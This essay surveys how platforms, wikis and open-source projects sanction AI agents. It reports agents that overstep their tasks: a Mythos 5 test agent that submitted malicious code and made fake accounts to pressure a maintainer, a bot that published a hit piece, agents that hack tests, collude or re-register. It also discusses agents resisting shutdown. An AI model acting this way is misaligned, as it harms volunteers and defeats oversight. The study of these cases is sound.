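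OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as message boards and said that the industry lacked clear standards for disclosing such behaviour, according to CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*. In a further statement, carried by Euronext, OpenAI said a wider review had so far found nothing that matched the "severity or scale" of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

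By that standard, most of what happens to a small wiki will look minor. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had also made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher built. These edits are trivial next to an attack on a company, but the teacher still has to find them, work out what they are and remove them.

### What the Wikimedia Foundation found

These reports prompted the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, to search its own records. It published the results in a statement on 5 October. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement at length.

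The foundation found unapproved edits, nearly all of them tests on practice pages that general readers don't see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation called these "potentially malicious". Agents had also tried and failed to misuse a note-taking service that the foundation hosts. The largest effect was on its servers, to which agents had sent millions of automated requests, and hundreds of thousands of queries to the service that searches Wikidata, the foundation's database of facts. This traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no evidence that agents had compromised its systems or used them to coordinate.

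The foundation attributed the activity to OpenAI cautiously, saying it "believes" that OpenAI ran the agents and describing those that had left notes about their tasks as "likely" OpenAI's. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a firmer statement from the foundation, that it can "confirm" it discovered activity by OpenAI's agents. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company appreciated the "detailed findings" and was helping to analyse them, but did not say that it accepted them all.

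The foundation also said that nobody had sought approval for these bots. The lack of approval matters most for the citation tool. English Wikipedia allows a very small number of test edits on practice pages without approval, so some of the other edits might have been allowed there if a responsible operator had been watching.

No rule about accounts would have prevented the heavy traffic, because anyone can read Wikipedia without an account. A website can limit how many requests it accepts from each address, but an operator can spread requests over many addresses.

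Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, reports that Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, complained of "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". Although the foundation has security staff, it did not publish an explanation for a May outage until October. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, notes the foundation's concern that many sites lack the staff or money to investigate at all. The foundation wants AI companies to make their systems easy for website owners to recognise, so that owners can choose how to deal with them.

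### Proportionate restrictions and volunteers' time

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) also calls for agents to identify themselves. It argues that, in return, a person who may use a website should normally be able to send an agent to use it for her, much as she may choose her own browser. The agent would have no rights beyond hers. The paper also calls for platforms to disclose how they treat agents and to restrict them only in proportion to concrete risks.

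Pattison and colleagues borrow a three-part test from constitutional law. A restriction must serve its aim, no milder measure can achieve that aim, and the restriction's drawbacks must not outweigh its benefits. The platform needs evidence about the kind of agent it is restricting, from past incidents or safety tests. Server load, fraud and privacy can all justify restrictions. The wish to keep a forum for human beings can too, but Pattison and colleagues would treat that as an exception that needs its own justification. They mainly target large commercial platforms, some of which have gone to court to keep agents out.

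Their case against blanket exclusion is partly practical. They argue that when platforms block everything automated, developers disguise their agents and both sides waste effort on an arms race. Wikipedia's experience gives this argument some support. TomWikiAssist lost its account sooner because it disclosed that it was an AI agent, which gives other operators a reason not to disclose their agents.

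They also consider the objection that agents are expensive to serve. Platforms told them that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. They reply that most automated load still comes from programs collecting training data, which their principles don't protect, and that agents could pay for access. But fees can only help with expenses such as servers, so they are little help to a wiki whose scarcest resource is the time of unpaid editors.

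The second part of the test, on milder measures, is where that time matters. Editors could judge each agent's article on its merits, which is milder than prohibiting them all. Suppose, for illustration, that an editor needs 20 minutes to check an agent's article and three hours to write a comparable one herself:

| Share of agents' articles worth keeping | Checking time for each article kept |
|---|---|
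| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 40% | 50 minutes |
| 10% | 200 minutes |

Checking articles takes less time than writing them if more than about 11% are worth keeping. On these figures, a wiki that refuses good agents wastes its volunteers' time, and Pattison and colleagues have a stronger case than the mood among Wikipedia's editors suggests.

The calculation changes if agents can submit as much as they like. A thousand articles a week would take 333 hours to check, which would fill the time of 67 volunteers who each give five hours. People who joined to write about birds or railways may not want to spend those hours checking a machine's footnotes. The wiki would have to limit submissions, perhaps to five a week from each operator. That rule would be proportionate and easy to run, but it works only if editors can tell operators apart. Moltbook's limit on each new account did not stop total posts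 from rising as accounts multiplied. Until a wiki can link agents to operators, a ban may be the mildest rule that keeps the work within its volunteers' capacity.

Wikipedia's rules allow approved bots and help with editing and translation, so they are not a blanket exclusion. In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Jimmy Wales said he wouldn't let an AI system edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough", but he thought agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. An editor can ignore an alert more safely than a bad article, but alerts would also need a limit if there were a thousand a week.

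The test is harder to justify for the teacher with the chemistry wiki. Pattison and colleagues derive it from the power a private body holds over other people's lawful conduct, and a teacher with a small website holds very little. She would also have to collect evidence about the agents, compare possible remedies and publish a policy, all in her spare time. Requiring a login to edit would probably take her a few minutes, but a student who wanted to correct a formula would then have to register.

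## Open-source projects: vouching, blocklists and fake accounts

Open-source software projects also depend on volunteers, but a stranger can't change their code directly. On GitHub, the website where many of these projects keep their code, a stranger proposes a change by submitting a *pull request*. A *maintainer*, one of the people who look after the project, reads it and decides whether to accept it. A bad pull request doesn't harm the software unless a maintainer accepts it, but reading it still takes time. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) quotes a maintainer who said that AI "changes the cost balance between generating and reviewing code".

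### What a maintainer can do on GitHub

A maintainer can close a pull request, which rejects that proposal but lets the account send another. She can block the account, which stops it from opening pull requests or commenting in her project but not in other people's. She can also restrict, for up to six months, who may take part in the project. The mildest setting shuts out accounts less than a day old. Stricter ones admit only people whose code the project has already accepted, or only *collaborators*, who have permission to change the code. Only GitHub can suspend an account from the whole site.

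Dana could get past a block and the one-day limit by opening a new account and waiting a day. The stricter settings would keep her out, but they would also keep out every honest newcomer.

GitHub's terms of service, as they stood in 2025, require a human to open each account, so an agent that registers itself breaks them. A person may set up a *machine account* for automated tasks, but she must accept the terms on its behalf, give a valid email address and take responsibility for what it does. She may have one free machine account in addition to her free personal account. The terms therefore make a person responsible for every agent, but a maintainer who receives a bad pull request sees only a username, and GitHub can't tell from an email address how many accounts one person has.

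### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun sent a pull request to matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The pull request proposed a small speed improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026), which projects use to mark easy jobs that help new contributors learn. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him by name.

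The agent wrote that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. In a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the attack as a 1,100-word rant meant to shame him into accepting the code. Closing the pull request had kept the code out of matplotlib, but the maintainers had no control over the agent's blog, and the agent went on submitting code to other projects.

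Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they wished. To prove they ran it, they were to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would have linked them to the agent without revealing their name, as Ford and Strauss recommend, though someone who had stolen the agent's credentials could also have passed the test.

Six days after the attack, a person who claimed to be the operator published an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and it switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator supervised it with short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering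 the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only to "act more professional".

The operator also published the agent's standing instructions, which called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down when it was right, but didn't tell it to attack anyone. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it while pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is that the agent was active for 59 hours without a break and published the post eight hours in. A person therefore probably didn't do all the work by hand, but the operator could still have sent an instruction at any point.

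No sanction is known to have reached the operator. Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive. He also asked GitHub to leave the account up as a public record. He had found clues to the operator's location but didn't share them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. The operator therefore lost at most the use of an account with a bad reputation, and could start another agent under a new name. Cutting off the operator's access to one model would have achieved little, because they already used several.

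Shambaugh contrasts this with the case of Ars Technica, a news site that covered the story using quotations from him that an AI tool had made up. Readers knew whom to blame, the site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh wants rules that would make operators equally easy to trace. He was also unusually well prepared, since he recognised the author as an agent and had time to publish a reply the same day.

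### How Vouch works

A few days before the attack, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a free tool that lets a project decide in advance whose pull requests it will consider. Willison presents it as a response to a flood of worthless AI-generated pull requests. Hashimoto (mitchellh) explains in *Vouch* that writing a plausible change used to take enough effort to deter most unqualified people, and that AI tools have removed this barrier.

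A project that uses Vouch keeps a text file with one username on each line. A plain username means someone has *vouched* for the contributor, while a minus sign in front means someone has *denounced* them, and a reason may follow. By default, only collaborators can change the list. If a stranger opens an issue (a public report or question) to introduce herself, a collaborator can approve her by replying "vouch" or shut her out by replying "denounce".

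When an account opens a pull request, Vouch checks whether the account is vouched for, denounced or unknown. It automatically closes pull requests from denounced accounts. Each project chooses whether Vouch also closes those from unknown accounts, so the same software can enforce either a list of approved contributors or a list of banned ones.

Vouch doesn't check whether a contributor is human, so a project could vouch for a reliable agent and denounce a careless person. Many people also send AI-written code from their own accounts. A denunciation can do them a lot of harm, because it attaches to a name they may have used for ten years. It does far less harm to someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who gave the agent its own accounts.

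### Lists of the banned and lists of the approved

| | List of banned accounts | List of approved accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Banned operator with a new account | Gets in | Stays out until someone vouches for her |
| Honest stranger | Gets in | Stays out until someone vouches for her |
| Typical mistake | Shuts out an honest contributor | Lets in a bad one, or ignores a good one |
| When maintainers do the work | After each bad contribution | Before each newcomer's first contribution |

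Suppose Dana sends one worthless pull request from each of 100 accounts, and a maintainer needs ten minutes to recognise each one. A blocklist saves none of the nearly 17 hours this takes, because maintainers ban each account only after reviewing its request. If the project accepts requests only from approved accounts, the software closes all 100 before anyone reviews them.

Dana would next have Finch write 100 polite introductions. At two minutes each, a maintainer would need more than three hours to review them. Some may also succeed, since a language model can write a convincing introduction. An approved list is therefore only as reliable as the maintainers' way of deciding whom to approve. They could ask newcomers to fix something small first, but Dana might get several spare accounts approved this way and keep them for later. A person would at least have to decide on each spare account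 separately, which is more than a waiting period requires.

Another difficulty is that Vouch lists people by their GitHub usernames, which they can change. A denounced operator could escape the list by renaming her account, without losing its history. If an approved contributor changed her username, a stranger could claim the old one and inherit her approval. GitHub also gives each account a permanent number, and listing accounts by that number would prevent both problems.

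### What an approved list costs an honest stranger

Many people contribute to a project only once. Someone who finds a bug in a program she uses at work may spend fifteen minutes fixing it and offer the fix to everyone else. If she must first introduce herself and wait two days for a reply, she may keep the fix to herself. Like the short-stay players in Friedman and Resnick's model, she won't return, so she gets no later benefit from the introduction and the wait.

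The wait for someone to vouch can also be unequal. A developer who has met a maintainer at a conference may get approval within minutes, while a student who knows nobody in the project depends on a busy volunteer reading her message. Unlike a fixed probation, her wait has no set end, and she may never get approval.

Hashimoto's remedy is to let projects read one another's lists. If ten projects trust each other's approvals, a newcomer has to prove herself to only one. Sharing also makes an approved account more valuable to its operator, who could lose her place in all ten projects by misbehaving in one. But a single careless approval would also let Dana into all ten.

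### How a wrong denunciation could spread

Sharing lists of denounced users carries the opposite risk. Suppose Omar contributes to ten projects, each with a 0.5% chance of wrongly denouncing him in a given year. A maintainer might mistake his writing for a language model's, for example, or a thief might use his account.

| | Chance that any project wrongly denounces Omar | Projects he loses if one does | Average loss |
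|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lists | 4.9% | Usually 1 | 0.05 projects |
| Shared lists | 4.9% | All 10 | 0.49 projects |

Sharing the lists makes the average damage about ten times as great, even though the maintainers are no more careless than before. Omar would also be shut out of any other project that read the lists, including projects he had never contacted. Because a denunciation doesn't have to include a reason, those projects' maintainers might have nothing to check.

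The projects could agree to act only when two of them had denounced the same person. Omar's risk of losing access to all ten would then fall from 4.9% to about 0.1%, if the projects decided independently. If one copied the other's entry, the second denunciation would add no evidence. Copying can also weaken appeals. If the original project removes Omar's name, projects that read its list directly will see the correction, but copies of the old list may remain elsewhere.

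*A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, by the developer rosslazer, describes a crawler that copies every Vouch list it can find on GitHub and uses them to calculate a score for each user. Approval from a project with many stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, counts for more. The developer planned to let projects approve contributors automatically from these scores. But Dana could create a project, star it from her other accounts and have it vouch for Finch. A project that chooses which lists to read can avoid this problem by ignoring Dana's list.

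### How 67 projects govern AI contributions

Few projects had any explicit rules on AI at the start of 2026. Yang and colleagues began with the 800 GitHub repositories that had the most stars and removed those that weren't software. Two researchers independently searched the rest for rules on AI-assisted contributions and found them in 37 projects. By following links from those projects' rules and discussions, they added 30 more, for a total of 58 repositories and nine wider communities. They then classified each project by the main reasoning behind its rules, as of February 2026:

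| Approach | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept AI-assisted work under special conditions | 40 (59.7%) | llama.cpp requires contributors to disclose all AI use |
| Refuse it | 14 (20.9%) | QEMU declines contributions that it believes contain AI-generated content |
| Apply the same quality standards to all work | 13 (19.4%) | curl holds contributors to the same duties whether or not they used AI |

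The categories overlap, and 23 projects mixed two approaches. Yang and colleagues chose projects that had rules, so the percentages don't describe open-source software as a whole. They studied the text of the rules and didn't test whether the rules work or whether maintainers enforce them.

The researchers identified 12 strategies across the 67 projects, including disclosure, proof of testing, limits on pull requests, and bans. The data-analysis library pandas may ban people who repeatedly break its rules, and curl, a tool for transferring data, immediately bans anyone who submits an invented security report. Yang and colleagues see such penalties mainly as support for other rules. Jaeger, a monitoring tool, limits how many pull requests a new contributor may have open at once. Dana could get round that limit by opening more accounts, as agents did on Moltbook.

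Other strategies don't depend on knowing who is behind an account. The drawing-software project tldraw stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders until GitHub offers better tools for managing them. curl stopped paying rewards for security reports because the money encouraged people to invent problems. Ending the rewards reduces what an offender can gain, so it works equally well against an operator with one account or a thousand. However, honest researchers also no longer get paid for finding real faults.

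A project can also require evidence with each contribution, from new and old accounts alike. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, audited 50 GitHub repositories and found none with a project-wide system for this. They designed one in which the contributor's agent prepares a package covering the change's risks, the evidence for it and the person responsible. Reviewers identified the correct risk level in 37 of 38 cases with the package and 15 of 37 without it. The experiment tested whether reviewers could find the information, but not whether they could tell when an agent had made up its evidence.

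### An agent that made its own fake accounts

In the examples so far, the operator opened the extra accounts. In July 2026, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, created them itself during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The agent's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its public models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the agent went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

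In the most serious run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). An outsider tested the code safely and warned the maintainers, who rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged the code in public. It also considered continuing under a new identity to finish its task, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Another agent left behind accounts with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used the accounts. Blocking one of those accounts would therefore have restricted agents that hadn't created it.

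AISI, the operator, stopped all the runs within an hour of its security team's alert, but the agents' unauthorised actions had begun three days earlier. GitHub confirmed that some of these actions broke its terms, and it worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted. This went much further than any known response to the matplotlib attack, largely because the operator was a public institution that reported itself. The incident supports Arbel and colleagues' argument that even a responsible operator can't foresee everything its agents do.

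An approved list would have helped the project, since Vouch could have closed the pull request automatically and the fake accounts couldn't have vouched for each other. But the agent also emailed the maintainers, and Vouch doesn't control email. If a maintainer can admit a stranger with a single word, a persuasive agent has a strong reason to target that maintainer.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen Mythos 5 manipulate real people in this way, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In partial mitigation, Anthropic noted that the agent had first tried permitted methods, and that a mistake in the instructions had made the task very difficult or impossible to complete with them. It also said the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour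 immediately.

Anthropic then replayed the run many times without real internet access. In replays that started from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that it might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the record showed that its targets were real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" had built up. If so, a maintainer who blocks the first fake account may be too late to change the agent's course, though the block still limits what that account can do.

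Newer Anthropic models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays. AISI cautions that these models also mention more often that they may be in a test, so they may have begun the attack less often only because they detected the test.

AISI's replays gave less reason to expect warnings to work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the agent's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, even though it usually said, correctly, that this would harm someone when asked separately. The results may differ from those of Anthropic's early replays because Anthropic put the concern into the model's own reasoning, while AISI added facts that the model still had to act on.

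A direct prohibition worked much better. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the agent continued in three of 25 replays. Some projects already publish rules for agents to read. JabRef, a program for managing references, tells agents never to submit code automatically. AISI's replays give some hope that such rules can influence an agent that reads them. But the prohibition in the replays was in the agent's own notes, which it may trust more than instructions on a stranger's website, and it still ignored the prohibition 12% of the time.

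## Simulated societies: do sanctions change what agents do?

AISI's replays tested how one agent responded to warnings. Other researchers have put groups of agents into simulated towns, teams and markets, and penalised those that broke the rules. These experiments can provide more evidence about deterrence than Johnson's simulation, in which no agent received a sanction.

### A town with four kinds of crime

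The most detailed experiment appears in *Guardrails Between Agents*, by David Hyland-Wood, Peter Robinson and Rob Ewin of CoordX. They rebuilt a simulated town called Emergence World. When the original town's ten agents ran on the model Grok, all of them died within four days amid extreme violence. The researchers used a later version of Grok in the rebuilt town because they wanted the hardest case.

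Each of the ten agents has a written profile and takes one turn every game hour. On its turn, it can use 39 tools, including ones for moving, talking, working and voting. Four of the tools are for crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. Agents earn credits by working, and they earn more if they have more "Influence". From the second study on, an agent gained 80 Influence each time it intimidated another.

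Victims and witnesses could report crimes. In one version of the rules, the software upheld a correct report with a probability taken from New South Wales police statistics, such as 48.6% for intimidation. In the other, it checked a signed record of every action and upheld every report of a real crime. An offender lost 210 Influence for a proven intimidation but could offend again in the next hour. Every agent's prompt described the rules.

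The researchers ran four studies, with 79 runs in all:

| Study | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusing crimes, allowing a limited number, only recording them, or doing nothing | No crimes where the software refused them; recording alone made little difference |
| 2 | Refusing crimes, or sanctioning them after a report at the police station | No crimes with refusal; more crimes with sanctions than with no rules at all |
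| 3 | Two kinds of proof, when agents could report from anywhere | 118 crimes with the signed record, 154 with witnesses |
| 4 | An honest host and a dishonest one | The dishonest host protected its own agents and punished innocent ones |

The second study hardly tested sanctions, because few victims walked to the police station to report crimes. The third study removed the need to go there, and agents then reported about a third of all crimes.

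### The agent that kept offending

In the third study, an agent called Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Offenders committed another crime after 49 of the sanctions, with a median gap of one game hour, or a single turn. Seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, when little time was left. Offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

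Anchor's profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict rather than as a penalty. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that an agent acts from its prompt and profile, so a sanction may not change its behaviour if the prompt stays the same. The same reasoning applies to Finch, because a ban does not change its page of instructions.

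Further runs support this account. When the researchers switched off the effects of Influence, crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three. If agents had mainly offended for the rewards, crime should have fallen more consistently.

But the penalty was also too small. The researchers estimated that an agent gained 80 Influence from an act of intimidation and lost an average of 69 with the signed record, or 34 with witnesses, because most crimes went unreported. An agent that only weighed gains against losses would therefore have carried on too. At the study's reporting rate, a penalty of 250 would have made intimidation a net loss under the signed record, but nobody knows whether Anchor would then have stopped.

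Anchor is also a poor guide to other agents, because an agent with instructions to create conflict may count a sanction as a success. The other nine received three sanctions between them, far too few to show how an ordinary agent behaves after one. Their crimes did vary with the rules, though:

| Rules | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no sanctions | 152 | 39 |
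| Study 2, witnesses | 249 | 18 |
| Study 2, signed record | 251 | 9 |
| Study 3, witnesses | 126 | 28 |
| Study 3, signed record | 107 | 11 |

In both studies the nine offended least when proof was certain. They were hardly ever sanctioned in the third study, so they may have responded to the prompt's description of enforcement. The pattern is only suggestive, because each row comes from five runs that varied widely. A better test would give the offender an ordinary goal, set a penalty larger than the gain, and write the sanction into the agent's instructions in half the runs.

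### Refusal, and a host that cheated

Blocking crimes worked regardless of Anchor's goals. In the second study, the software blocked 37 attempted crimes, 36 of them by Anchor, and no crime took place. But the rule has to cover every harmful action. In one run of the first study, agents used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching. The researchers didn't measure what honest agents lose when a platform removes tools. They also designed the system they tested, although they registered their predictions in advance and published their data.

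The fourth study tested what happens when the enforcer is dishonest. It divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the platform, ignored its own agents' crimes and filed false reports against others. This host upheld none of 42 genuine complaints and all 55 false ones. When every organisation checked the signed record for itself, the same tricks produced no crimes and no false convictions.

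The victims didn't adapt to the dishonest host. Agents of the other two organisations filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none succeeded, and nobody proposed expelling the offenders. Grok agents in this town therefore seem to have learned little from how the authorities treated them, whether fairly or unfairly.

### Rejecting a teammate's cheat

A sanction might also discourage agents that see another agent receive it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes close to testing this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

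When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat marked as accepted. Most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) then cheated.

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) count rejecting an agent's output as a kind of penalty. But Vaid's cheating teammate lost only the credit for one piece of work and faced no restriction afterwards, and the agents whose behaviour Vaid measured had only read about the rejection. The result therefore shows that labelling bad work doesn't stop others from copying it, but not how an agent responds to its own ban.

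One experiment did mention a penalty. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate "was penalized", copying fell from 96% to 68%. Either the correction or the punishment could have caused the fall, and the line didn't specify what the teammate had lost.

Agents likely copied rejected cheats because the cheats still showed how to pass the test. Similarly, if a knowledge base banned Finch but left its articles online under a notice about the ban, other agents might use them as a model. Vaid suggests testing whether deletion works better.

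Simple warnings were more effective than labels. When no one had marked the cheat as accepted, a single message from an honest teammate that named the faulty test and the rule, but threatened no penalty, cut the number of agents who cheated from 61 of 80 to 12. Two such messages cut it to two. But once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

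### Penalties that reduced offences

Money had a clearer effect in a simulated market. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A seller made $4 on a high-quality product advertised honestly and $6 on a poor one advertised as high-quality. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and could then leave a bad rating.

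In a second version of the market, a seller could back its claim with an $8 deposit. A misled buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and receive the deposit, which turned the seller's $6 gain into a $2 loss. Dishonest sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, and honest sellers and buyers both did better. Deception stops paying once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

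The size of the effect is uncertain, because each version had only five runs. In other runs, the researchers let sellers talk to one another and posted bad business news in their chat. Dishonest sales then fell to between seven and ten per run without any deposits, fewer than with deposits in the main comparison. The researchers don't explain this drop.

Penalties have also worked in other experiments. Idowu and colleagues describe a study by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices high together. The programs did this less as the researchers increased a penalty in the learning rule. That penalty changed the programs themselves, which a website can't do to Finch because it doesn't control how Finch's model is trained.

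*Guardrails Between Agents* reviews more earlier studies in which sanctions worked. In simulated legal decisions, agents chose crime less often when they believed the punishment was more severe. In a donation game, being able to punish others helped agents running on one model keep cooperating. The review also covers *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), in which some models cooperated and joined an institution that could punish free-riders, but models that reason step by step often stayed out and contributed little.

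*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that punishment failed to raise contributions among AI agents in a similar game. Players decide how much to contribute to a common fund, and can then pay to punish one another. When punishment is possible, people contribute about twelve tokens more in the final round. The agents contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens fewer, regardless of model size, partly because they punished larger contributors more. A platform that lets agents sanction one another could have the same problem.

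### Markets where agents could change identity

Lei and colleagues also gave sellers a command that erased their ratings and let them start again. Together, sellers used it 10.6 times per run, about once each. In separate interview questions, they chose a fresh start 63.4% of the time, but the question described every seller as having earned many bad reviews through fraud, whether or not this was true.

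These sellers gained nothing by re-registering, because buyers bought every product regardless of ratings. They also apparently gave up a round of sales, since the prompt allowed one action per round. But they may have expected a benefit, because they had read in the prompt that a higher rating might attract buyers. The experiment therefore shows that agents will re-register when a platform allows it, even if it does them no good.

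In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested the buyers' side. One dishonest operator ran up to nine of the twelve sellers in a used-car market. Whenever one of its identities fell below a rating of 0.3, the program replaced it with a new one rated 0.8. Three dishonest sellers took less than 5% of revenue, and nine took 10% to 17%. Buyers partly protected themselves by buying less, and bids fell from about ten per step to six.

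The program changed identities automatically, so this experiment doesn't test whether an agent would choose to. It is also unclear how often the program did so, because the dishonest sellers' ratings typically settled between 0.4 and 0.5, above the threshold for a change. Instructing buyers to compare price, description and rating cut the dishonest sellers' share of revenue by about 30% when there were six of them.

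None of the experiments in this section tests whether a sanction still works once the offender can re-register. Neither market banned anyone, and neither study compared a market that allowed new identities with one that didn't. Gatta and colleagues predict that losing a reputation deters offenders less when they can quickly attract business again under a new identity, but their work is theoretical. To test this prediction, researchers would have to run the same market with and without bans, and with and without new identities.

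### Removing an agent or its memory

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) simulated a platform with 100 harmless agents and ten malicious ones, and the platform banned a fifth of the malicious group in each of five rounds. The remaining malicious agents studied what each banned accomplice had posted and changed their behaviour. The share of malicious agents that the detector recognised fell from about 90% to 75%, though the platform never banned a harmless agent. The bans reduced the malicious group because no banned agent came back. If each had returned under a new name, there would still have been ten malicious agents, and they would have been harder to detect.

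A new agent can also pick up an old agent's habits. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) examines pairs of agents that had learned to approve each other's work without the evidence that their rules required. The researchers replaced one or both members of each pair while the reward for colluding continued. The table shows how often collusion returned within five episodes:

| Model | One colluder stayed | Both agents were new |
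|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 runs | 2 of 15 runs |
| Gemini | 13 of 15 runs | 4 of 15 runs |

Collusion still returned in 69 of the 90 runs where a different model replaced the partner. A platform that bans one member of a group may therefore achieve little if the others keep their memories.

Vaid found a similar effect in single agents. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Statelessness usually makes sanctions harder, but here it also removed most of the increase in cheating. An operator can use this by erasing an agent's memory, but a platform normally can't access that memory.

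### Kolt's dilemma

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, gives a general reason to expect sanctions to deter AI agents only weakly. The law controls employees, company directors and other human agents by threatening things they value, such as their money, licence, freedom or reputation. AI agents don't value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence would affect them. Even switching an agent off may be difficult if a business depends on it or the agent resists.

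Developers could try to give agents such interests, but Kolt thinks this might backfire. An agent that cared about its own money would have a reason to put its interests ahead of its client's, which is the conflict that the law of agency tries to prevent. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down, which is one of the main ways to stop an agent that is causing harm.

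Lei and colleagues' market suggests that sanctions can work on agents with no interests beyond their task. The sellers' task was to maximise profit, and the deposit made fraud unprofitable. This fits Arbel and colleagues' view that agents can respond to penalties that affect their goals. A knowledge base could influence Finch by refusing articles that mention Dana's client, while a lower reputation score might have no effect. But an agent that pursues a goal may also look for ways around a sanction, and opening a new account is an easy way to do that.

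Kolt also observes that penalties address motivation, while AI agents often fail because they lack competence. If Finch invents studies because its model can't reliably recall real ones, a penalty won't improve its recall. A penalty could still help by prompting Dana to give Finch a tool for looking up studies.

### What each sanction requires

Idowu and colleagues sort sanctions by what they take away. Score penalties lower an agent's reward or reputation. Capability sanctions remove tools, memory or ways to communicate. Participation sanctions confine an agent to low-value dealings, remove it temporarily or ban it permanently. They warn that a developer could change 1% of a sanctioned model and present it as a new one, though Dana wouldn't need to change even that much.

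For a platform that can't see inside an agent, it is more useful to ask what each sanction requires of the agent:

| Sanction | Must the agent care about the loss? | Must it remember? | Does it still apply to a new account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reputation, fine or threatened ban, as a deterrent | Yes, unless its operator does | Yes, unless its operator does | Only if someone links the accounts |
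| Warning | No, but it must tend to follow instructions | Yes, or the platform must repeat the warning | Only if new accounts see it too |
| Rate limit, removal of tools or exclusion | No | No | Only if someone links the accounts |
| Refusal of a harmful action from any account | No | No | Yes |

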